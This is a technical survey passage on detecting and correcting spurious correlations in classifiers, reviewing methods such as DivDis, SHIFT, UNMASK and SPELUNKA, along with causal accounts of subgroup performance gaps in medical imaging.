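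That replacement worked poorly here. In an ablation with three colours per shape, the method did much better with true colours than with predicted ones. Tsirigotis and colleagues conclude that recovering the hidden variable remains an open problem in this setting. They credit the method's gain to its other part, self-supervised pretraining, in which they first train the network on the same images without labels so that it produces similar features for altered copies of one image.

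Other figures in the paper support this. A linear classifier fitted to the pretrained features in the standard way scored 66.1% on the balanced test set, compared with 47.7% for standard training from scratch. On familiar combinations, the same kind of classifier predicted the true shape 98.2% of the time, so its predictions there could contain little information about the colour.

The pretraining may also have brought in outside knowledge. For this dataset, the alterations included random colour changes and conversion to greyscale, which encourage the network to treat a red cube and a grey cube alike. Choosing them in effect built in the assumption that colour matters less than shape, although a linear classifier could still recover colour from the features for 87% of the balanced test images.

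### Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, supply this kind of knowledge deliberately. They give the network a small set of pairs that share a label and differ only in the spurious feature, such as one bird on two backgrounds. For each image, they compute a matrix $R$ whose entries are the contributions of each internal feature to the score of each class. A loss then measures how far apart the two matrices in a pair are:

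$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert R_i - R_i' \rVert_F$$

A network could make this loss zero by treating all images alike, so a second term keeps images with different labels at least a fixed distance apart.

Each training step first updates the network along the gradient $g_C$ of the combined pair loss, then along the gradient of the ordinary classification loss. The length of the second update depends on $\delta$, the share of pairs whose two images receive different predictions. If $\delta$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the method rescales the classification gradient to a fraction $\alpha$ of the length of $g_C$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $g_C$ is ten times as long as the classification gradient, which prioritizes correcting the spurious feature. Below the threshold, the classification gradient can be up to twice as long as $g_C$.

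They tested this on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for standard training and 56.7% for the best competing method, which uses text to guide which parts of the image the network uses. Accuracy was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature, the method scored 86.7% and the best competitor 72.9%.

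The pairs show that the background is irrelevant, but they also add images from the missing group, since pasting a waterbird onto land creates one. The competing methods had no such images, so part of the 30-point lead comes from the extra data.

Results on CelebA were weaker. Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change the apparent gender of a face while keeping the hair colour. With 1,208 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but it varied a lot between runs, and Just Train Twice scores 81.1% without any pairs. Surner and colleagues explain that gender and hairstyle are hard to change separately, and that editing introduces other differences from real photographs. The two images in a pair therefore differ in more than the spurious feature, and the correction pushes the network to ignore those other differences too.

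The method's settings are also hard to choose. A strict threshold of 0.1 worked best on Waterbirds-100 and on coloured digits, while CelebA needed one of about 0.5. For the digits, Surner and colleagues tuned the method on part of the test set, where the correlation is reversed. A developer whose validation data also lack the missing combinations can't do that, and would have to test the settings on more constructed images.

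The method assumes that someone can name the spurious feature and change it without changing anything else. An editor can paint over a hospital's scanner tag, but changing only a patient's age is much harder.

### Models trained to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature in advance. It trains one network with two final classifiers, called heads. Both must fit the labelled data, but their predictions on a separate set of unlabelled data should be statistically independent. The method penalises the mutual information between the two predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$:

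$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) \,\|\, p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big)$$

Training the heads only to disagree wouldn't be enough, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer. If the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, a cow detector and a grass detector agree on exactly half of them. Their mutual information is zero, so this pair is an ideal solution.

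A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the more accurate head. In the example, one photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on versions of the usual benchmarks from which they removed the minority groups.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
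|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth (spurious: lipstick) | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, "attractive" (spurious: smiling) | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The comparison gives DivDis an advantage, because the other methods had no unlabelled data from the missing groups and weren't designed for this problem. In a fairer test, two alternatives used the same number of labelled target images as DivDis. One added them to standard training, and the other refitted the last layer on them. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either alternative did with 128.

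DivDis also seems to preserve core features that standard training loses. Lee and colleagues tested it on images that combine a digit with a car or truck. The digit always matched the vehicle in training but was unrelated to it in the test data, which mixed familiar and new combinations. DivDis was over 75% accurate on the test data, while the other methods did no better than guessing (50%). Heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person could have chosen the right head without labelling any new images.

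The gains were smaller on chest X-rays. DivDis raised the score for detecting pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain from 0.717 to 0.737, where guessing would score 0.5. To get this result, Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images so that half had drains, which required a record of which images had them.

### How much the unlabelled data matter

A serious weakness of DivDis is that its accuracy depends on the mix of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the spurious feature matched the label in these data. DivDis worked best at 50%. D-BAT, a similar method that trains a second model to disagree with the first on all the unlabelled data, worked best at 0%. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix was not the best one for the method.

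In the cow example, if the background matches the animal in 95% of the unlabelled photographs, a cow detector and a grass detector agree on 95% of them. When both animals are equally common, the detectors' mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, so the method penalises the pair of heads it should find. Unlabelled data from the place of deployment may well be similar, because a correlation that was perfect in training will often still be strong elsewhere.

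The choice of network matters almost as much. Replacing the best architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and no choice was best on both datasets that Benoit and colleagues tried. Which network does better can also depend on the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, they kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, a simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%; with the other, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%.

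Training more than two models didn't help. When Benoit and colleagues gave DivDis three, four or five heads on Waterbirds with the second-best network, worst-group accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, even though they counted only the best head each time. They also proved that a diverse set of models may not include a useful one. For $n$ unlabelled images and two classes, there can be $2n - 1$ models (1,999 for 1,000 images) that all fit the training data, with each pair agreeing on at most half of the images and no model more than 50% accurate.

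DivDis assumes that the missing combinations occur in the unlabelled data, in roughly the right proportion, and that the network tends to learn meaningful features. The person who labels the few images used to choose between the models must also know the right answers, but need not know which feature caused the disagreement. A successor, *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025), uses a loss that encourages models to disagree selectively and confidently.

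### Removing irrelevant features by hand

A person can also look inside the model and decide which of its features have nothing to do with the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call their version of this SHIFT. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity $x$ as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret:

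$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the model's activity, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the current input activates it, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output depends on each feature, and keep the features with a large effect.
2. Inspect each of these features, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely.
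3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that tells professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier used a small language model with 70 million parameters. Of the 67 features that affected the classifier's output, they judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The table gives results on a balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender 50% of the time.

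| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing the 55 features that best predict gender on balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT came within 3 points of training on balanced data without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Choosing the features by human judgement also gave better results on the worst group than choosing them with balanced data. Retraining could have undone the correction because gender still predicted every label in the training data, but reliance on gender fell slightly instead.

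However, the test favoured SHIFT. Marks and colleagues present it as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing them beforehand, but the people who judged the features had designed the test around gender, which is also easy to recognise from the words that activate a feature. Someone who had never thought of metal tokens in chest X-rays might see a feature that responds to a bright patch near the shoulder and assume it detects anatomy.

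The procedure is also limited by the autoencoder, which left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. Nobody can inspect a spurious feature in that part. The autoencoder's features must also be ones that people can understand. When Marks and colleagues tried the procedure with single neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned that version.

The later paper *ACE and Diverse Generalization* says such methods have shown early promise but are far from reliable for predicting how a model will behave on new kinds of data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still describes SHIFT as a procedure in which a person analyses the features and manually removes the unwanted ones. That person doesn't need examples of the missing combinations, but must know the task well enough to recognise that a nurse's gender is irrelevant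 to it.

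## Can an unrecorded spurious feature be found and named?

Automated tools can find features that nobody recorded and describe them in words, and some can test whether a model relies on them. No tool can determine from the data alone that relying on a feature is a mistake. Most of the evidence for these tools comes from correlations that researchers already knew about, so it is a poor guide to how often the tools would find a new one.

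### What a discovery tool can claim

When a tool reports a feature, the result may mean that the feature is correlated with the label in the data, that the model uses it, or that using it is wrong for the task. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature goes with the label | Counts, confirmed on data that played no part in the search | Sentence pairs with "never" are more often contradictions |
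| The model uses the feature | A change to the feature alone that changes the prediction | Removing "never" makes the model less sure of a contradiction |
| Using it is wrong | A judgement about the task | Two sentences can agree even if one contains "never" |

Counting how often a feature appears with a label can't show that a model uses the feature, because models ignore some strong correlations in their training data. Comparing predictions on examples with and without the feature isn't enough either, since the examples may differ in other ways.

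Even a perfect intervention doesn't show that a feature is spurious. In the digit example from *ZIN*, recolouring a digit would change a standard model's prediction under either process, but using colour is a mistake only under process A. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, accept this limit: "Domain expertise is ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious."

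### UNMASK: proposing and testing features of text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers. Their method, published in August 2026, has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
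2. A second language model checks the code, GPT-4o repairs it, and the method merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that go with a label in 70% of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30%.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The classifier counts as using the pattern if this lowers its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.
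5. Each confirmed pattern divides the examples of every label into those with it and those without it. These groups can then serve for retraining.

On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, which the method reduced to 172 distinct ones before keeping the ten strongest. BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten, and its successor RoBERTa used six. The table shows four of the ten. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present.

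| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT after removal | Use confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "Is", "was" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
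| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as proof that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses the feature. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 27 edited examples. The drop was also nearly as large as the one for negation words, which had 421. The third row is better evidence, since the same 78 edited examples had a clear effect on BERT and almost none on RoBERTa.

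On CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, the method found ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Six contained words for religious, racial or other identities. Together, these six patterns covered six of the eight identities the dataset records, all except male and female. Retraining BERT's last layer with groups from nine of the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

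A simpler search for the ten words most associated with a label found only insults, and its groups gave 64.8%, so proposing whole patterns was useful here. But even with the right patterns, one still has to choose how to use them. On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer with the discovered groups coincided with a fall in worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Combining BERT instead with a small model given only the discovered patterns raised accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

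The CivilComments list also shows why someone has to judge which patterns are essential to the task. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, although the edits often removed other patterns too. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this pattern looks more like a core feature than a spurious one. UNMASK's prompt tells GPT-4o to leave out patterns that are essential to the task, but no later step tests whether it did so correctly.

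As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where words like "terrible" are part of what the task measures. They tested 13 patterns and found that BERT used none. This is some evidence that the method avoids false alarms, but it comes from one training run, and nobody had shown independently that BERT ignores those words.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers for testing reward models, which score answers during training. In one part, answers over 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with preferred answers (22.7). The highest ratio, 161, was for refusals of prompts about personal information, where refusing may well be the right answer. In another part, none of 95 candidates passed.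 They ran only the first three steps and tested no reward model, so these results don't show that any model has learned the patterns.

### SPELUNKA: finding features through captions

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unexpected associations in vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text. Their method, from October 2026, needs neither class labels nor group labels. One model writes a caption for every image, and another extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. The method merges words with the same meaning, then ranks the images by how well they match a query such as "person". For each property $e$, it compares the share of top-ranked images that have the property with the share in the whole set:

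$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

It reports differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, usually with a minimum size of 5 points.

Captions contain mistakes. Suppose the captioner mentions a property in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Then, on average,

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

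With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. The apparent difference has the right direction whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This assumes that the captioner makes the same mistakes on the top-ranked images as on the rest. If it tends to write "water" when an image contains a duck, a search for "duck" could show an excess of water that isn't in the images.

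Chance matters too. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed difference lies within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k} + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of its expected value, where $n$ is the number of images. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 15 points. The bound is cautious, but it doesn't guarantee the direction of a 5-point difference.

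Parent and colleagues say that their method recovered the known link between bird type and background in Waterbirds without using the dataset's labels. Their evidence is that "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" appeared often in captions of the test images. This shows that the captions mention backgrounds, which is necessary for discovering the correlation, but not that the backgrounds correlate with bird type or that a model uses them.

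Their test with a planted feature is much stronger. They turned a random half of a set of television photos grey and asked a model for "expensive". None of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen about once in a million tries if the model ignored colour. Removing the black-and-white concept from the query brought the share of grey images back to about half. Because the conversion was random, greyness carried no information about a television's price, so the model was clearly wrong to use it.

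In FairFace, a set of face photographs, the share of images described as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher in one model's top results for "person" than in the whole set. Parent and colleagues checked 15 such findings on a second set of faces, and 14 went in the same direction. They also used 16 discovered properties to predict whether an image would be among the top 5%, with an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. A legitimate property can raise that score as much as a spurious one, and they say the method doesn't replace human judgement.

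### Can detection supply the group labels?

In April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested whether the detection method SpRAy can supply the labels that most correction methods need. SpRAy records which parts of each image, or which internal features, influenced the model's prediction, and clusters the images by the similarity of these records. A person then looks at the clusters and decides which reflect a spurious feature.

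The study compared five correction methods. Four need group labels: last-layer retraining, group DRO, P-ClArC (removes the spurious feature's direction from the network's internal activity) and RR-ClArC (penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction). The fifth, CFKD, edits images until the model's prediction changes. If a teacher says the true class hasn't changed, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label.

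The experiments used five image collections in nine versions. Apart from the follicle images, each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, with ten in each rare group. The table gives average group accuracy, and its two columns for group labels show averages over the four methods that need those labels.

| Task (spurious feature) | Rare groups | Uncorrected | True group labels | SpRAy labels | CFKD |
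|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness | 2 | 51.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% | 94.5% |
| Same | 1 | 68.1% | 82.2% | 78.1% | 91.5% |
| Smiling in CelebA (watermark) | 2 | 51.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 79.6% |
| Same | 1 | 59.4% | 67.1% | – | 86.6% |
| Blond hair in CelebA (gender) | 2 | 72.7% | 73.8% | – | 79.1% |
| Same | 1 | 76.2% | 77.5% | – | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue slides (hospital's colour tint) | 2 | 55.3% | 72.3% | – | 78.7% |
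| Same | 1 | 75.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | As collected | 72.5% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 83.9% |

SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions and was consistently accurate only for the artificial squares. In the smiling task, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. On the three versions with real photographs and usable labels, the average gain from correction was 7.4 points with true labels and 3.5 with SpRAy's.

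These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers outlined clusters by hand after much tuning. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the labels.

CFKD did best in six of the nine versions and needs no group labels, but it needs the teacher. The study's teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which a developer with an unrecorded spurious feature wouldn't have. A person could be the teacher instead and would only have to recognise the class. They would make 4,000 judgements if there were four edited images for each of 1,000 originals.

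SpRAy also found features that the researchers hadn't planned. It grouped some tissue slides by a black bar that crossed the image and appeared in only one class, and some CelebA photographs by background colour. The study counted these cases as failures to find the intended feature, although the black bar could have been the kind of feature a developer would want detection to find.

### Testing for misses and false alarms

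Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explain why a false-alarm rate is hard to measure on real data. A reported failure that matches no known one may be either false or new. Telling which requires a complete list of the model's failures, which nobody has for real photographs.

To test tools that look for unrecorded failures, researchers generate artificial images of shapes and train a network to detect squares. They mislabel certain kinds of training image so that the network fails on exactly those kinds. They can then calculate the share of planted failures that a tool finds and the share of its reports that match none of them. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) summarises one result of this work, that existing tools struggled when a model had several failures at once, as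 real models may well have.

Plumb and colleagues also describe how a tool that searches for errors can exaggerate them. If a model is right about 90% of zebras photographed with people, a tool could return only the other 10% and make it seem that the model always fails on such pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model can expose a planted feature that the user doesn't know about. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of X-rays or dog photographs, and trained some models that relied on the addition and others that didn't. They compared three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for named concepts, and lists of influential training images. None reliably exposed an unknown feature. Heat maps also suggested that a model used the planted feature when it didn't.

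In a study with 200 participants, one group was told about possible spurious features and the other was not. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the problem. In the informed group, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible features. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown correlations and proposes a way to compare explanations.

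The newer tools avoid one of these problems by proposing features themselves, so the user doesn't have to think of them. But UNMASK's success on MultiNLI is weak evidence that it can find something new, because researchers had published the negation and word-overlap shortcuts years before, and those papers were probably in GPT-4o's training data. Parent and colleagues planted a single feature and gave no false-alarm rate. A more convincing test would hide several features from the people running the tool and include some models that don't use them.

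### How many finds are due to chance?

A tool that checks many candidates will find some correlations by chance. UNMASK tested 172 patterns against three labels on MultiNLI, for a total of 516 tests. If no pattern were related to any label, an ordinary 5% significance threshold would still produce about 26 false positives.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 516 relations are real and that the test detects 80% of them. It would report 16 real relations and 496 × 0.05 ≈ 25 false ones, so about 60% of the relations it reports would be false. Repeating the test on separate data would remove most of the false ones, since only about one of the 496 would pass a 5% threshold twice. UNMASK does this and also uses a stricter threshold, designed to keep false relations to about 5% of those it reports.

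SPELUNKA applies its 95% interval to each property separately. With 200 unrelated properties, about ten would pass by chance, although the minimum size of 5 points should remove some of them. The check on a second set of faces gives a rough estimate of the error rate. A false find would have the same direction in both sets about half the time, so one disagreement in 15 suggests about two false finds.

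Stricter statistics don't remove correlations that are real in the sample but meaningless outside it. In one subset of RewardBench2, UNMASK found that answers naming a Harry Potter house were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise from one topic. The pattern had passed the test on both parts of the data, so dismissing it required knowledge of the benchmark.

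## How can different causes of failure be told apart without a reference distribution?

A developer can't identify the cause of a failure from performance figures alone. If a model finds fewer cases of a disease in one subgroup of patients than in another, it may be missing real cases, the recorded diagnoses may be wrong, or the dataset may contain unusually difficult cases from that subgroup. These problems need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can make the model worse. To tell them apart, the developer needs new evidence, such as diagnoses by independent experts or a sample from the population where the model will be used.

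### One gap, three explanations

In this example with invented numbers, a test set contains 100 recorded cases of a disease from subgroup A and 100 from subgroup B. A model finds 90 of the cases in A and 60 of those in B.

If every label is right, the model misses 40 real cases in B. Adding training data from B or giving its existing cases more weight may help.

But the 40 labels could be wrong, for instance because a program that extracts diagnoses from doctors' reports misread "no sign of pneumonia". In that case, the model found every real case in B, and giving more weight to B's recorded cases would teach it the program's mistakes.

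The gap could also come from the sampling. Suppose the model finds every easy case and half of the hard ones. If A's sample has 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, the model finds 80 + 10 = 90. If B's has 20 easy and 80 hard, perhaps because B's hospital archived mostly hard scans, it finds 20 + 40 = 60. If 80% of cases are easy in both full populations, the model would find 90% of cases in each, and the gap would disappear.

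| Explanation | Experts re-examine the 40 missed cases in B | Share of B's cases found in a new sample with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses real cases | They confirm all 40 | 60% |
| The 40 labels are wrong | They reject all 40 | 100% |
| The test set has too many hard cases | They confirm all 40 | 90% |

Relabelling exposes wrong labels, but it can't distinguish a model that misses ordinary cases from a test set full of hard ones. A new sample from the target population can, as long as experts label it. If the faulty program labelled it, the model would again find 60% of the recorded cases, the same result as if it were missing real ones. A hundred new cases would be enough to distinguish a model that finds 60% of cases from one that finds 90%, but if 5% of patients have the disease, finding a hundred cases means examining about 2,000 patients.

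The experts should also check patients recorded as healthy. If B's doctors overlooked some cases, the test set counts those patients as healthy, and re-examining only the recorded cases would miss them. Several causes can also occur together. If experts rejected 15 of the 40 labels and confirmed 25, the model would have found 60 of 85 real cases, or 71%.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

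Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, classify such causes with causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In their simplest graph for medical images, the disease affects its visible signs, $X_Z$, and the label, $Y$. The patient's subgroup affects other visible features, $X_A$, such as anatomy or the marks of a particular scanner. Nothing links the subgroup to the disease, so $X_A$ adds no information about the label once $X_Z$ is known:

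$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

An extra arrow from the subgroup breaks this equation. The type of disparity depends on where the arrow points:

1. In a prevalence disparity, it points to the disease, which is more common in one subgroup.
2. In a presentation disparity, it points to the visible signs, so the same disease looks different.
3. In an annotation disparity, it points to the label, so similar patients get different labels.

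Each type has versions that a model should learn and versions that it shouldn't. Jones and colleagues give an example of both.

| Disparity | The model should learn it | The model shouldn't learn it | Remedy for the harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes who appears in the data | More data, resampling, or hiding the subgroup from the model |
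| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | Better data, since it is unclear whether any general method works |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels scans less accurately from reports in one language | Relabelling by one consistent rule |

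The recommended approach for the versions that a model should learn is standard training, sometimes with the subgroup as an extra input. For example, hiding a patient's age from a model for Alzheimer's disease would only make its predictions worse.

Biased selection into the dataset can produce any of the three disparities. The graph represents this selection with a variable for whether a person appears in the data, with arrows from whatever affects that. Suppose 10% of people in each of two subgroups have a skin disease, and everyone who has it visits a clinic. If half of the healthy people in one subgroup also visit, but a tenth of those in the other do, the clinics' records show the disease in 18% of patients from the first subgroup and 53% from the second. The disease is equally common in both populations, so the remedy is to sample differently or to correct for who visits.

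### Why the data can't settle it

Jones and colleagues argue that observational data can't distinguish a harmful disparity from a legitimate one, because images, labels and subgroup records alone don't show how the disparity arose. The distinction depends on whether the disparity should exist where the model will be used, which can't be determined from the training data. Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased place of use and ask whether the disparity would still exist there. Answering that takes medical knowledge and sometimes an ethical judgement.

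Different types of disparity can also produce the same data. Suppose that, among patients with a certain shadow on their scans, doctors labelled 80% as sick in one subgroup but only 40% in the other. The shadow might have a harmless cause more often in the second subgroup, which is a presentation disparity. Or 80% of these patients might be sick in both subgroups, and doctors labelled half of the sick patients in the second as healthy. Both explanations fit the recorded data, as with shape and colour in the digit example, but here even a perfect record of the subgroup doesn't help to tell them apart.

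A dispute over chest X-rays illustrates the problem. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models wrongly called sick patients healthy at different rates across subgroups in three datasets. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the subgroups also differed in age and in how common each disease was, so a single decision threshold for everyone would be expected to produce unequal error rates. They added that if doctors had underdiagnosed some subgroups, as the original study assumed, the labels used to score the models would contain the same error. Weng and colleagues, who studied breast tissue as an explanation for gaps between the sexes, also found signs of widespread label errors in chest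 X-ray collections. The models may still have been unfair, but the measured gap doesn't identify what to fix.

### Detecting wrong labels without correct ones

Whether a model repeats a labelling error depends on how easily it can recognise the affected subgroup. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this with the identity

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

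where $a$ is the subgroup. If the image $x$ reveals the subgroup, the model can learn a separate rule for each one, including a wrong rule. If it doesn't, the model has to apply a blend of the rules to everyone, and the correct labels from the other subgroup can outweigh the errors.

Researchers tested how mislabelling one subgroup affects accuracy, using eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute. In each, they changed 25% of the subgroup's positive training labels to negative, then tested the model against unaltered labels. Classifiers identified a patient's sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing) but poorly from photographs of the retina (0.64). The wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy where this score was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled subgroup generally lost more accuracy as the score rose.

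In the constructed example, the model could disagree with 40 wrong labels only because it hadn't learned the labelling error. If the subgroup were easy to recognise and the training labels had the same error, the model would tend to repeat it. It would then agree with the faulty test labels, and the gap would shrink or disappear even though the model was wrong about real patients. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, a 2025 study of mammograms, warns that choosing a decision threshold on biased labels can harm one or all subgroups even when they are hard to recognise.

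Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, try to detect wrong labels without any correct ones. In segmentation, the label is an outline, such as the border of a skin lesion. They train models on part of the data, predict outlines for the rest, and count the pixels $\mathcal{E}_i$ where a confident prediction contradicts the annotation. Their error rate for image $i$ is

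$$\widehat{\text{LER}}_i = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_i|}{|Y_i \cup \hat Y_i|}$$

where $Y_i$ is the annotated area and $\hat Y_i$ the predicted one. A higher average in one subgroup suggests worse labels there, and a related measure estimates whether its annotators drew the outlines too large or too small.

This is a good way to choose which images experts should check first, but it can't replace the experts, because it relies on disagreement between model and label, which is what needs explaining. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may reflect errors in the model. Their correction also requires knowing which subgroup has the cleaner labels. They can guess that it is the one with the lower loss early in training, but that subgroup may just have easier images. For a collection of skin images with one annotation each, they conclude that label error may not be the only reason for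 the differences they observed.

### Why the best model can have unequal scores

Subgroup scores can mislead even when the labels are correct and the data represent the population well. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model generally performs differently across subgroups whose data differ. This result assumes the goal is to predict as accurately as possible for every subgroup.

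One of their simulations makes this easy to check. Half of one subgroup has a condition, but only 10% of the other does. A single measurement $x$ averages 1 in people with the condition and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both subgroups. The best estimate of a person's log-odds of having the condition is

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, a)}{P(Y=0 \mid x, a)} = 2x + \log\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}$$

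where $\pi_a$ is how common the condition is in subgroup $a$. The table gives the exact results implied by these settings if the model predicts the condition whenever the risk exceeds 50%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it finds, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it classifies correctly.

| Model | How common the condition is | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
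|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subgroup | 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Knows the subgroup | 10% | 46% | 98% | 93% |
| Doesn't know the subgroup | 50% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Doesn't know the subgroup | 10% | 72% | 92% | 90% |

The model that is given the subgroup has a sensitivity gap of 38 points, although no model could be more accurate for either subgroup. Withholding the subgroup eliminates the gap but lowers accuracy for both. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, a sensitivity of 46% may still be unacceptable, but a developer can address that by lowering the risk threshold for acting.

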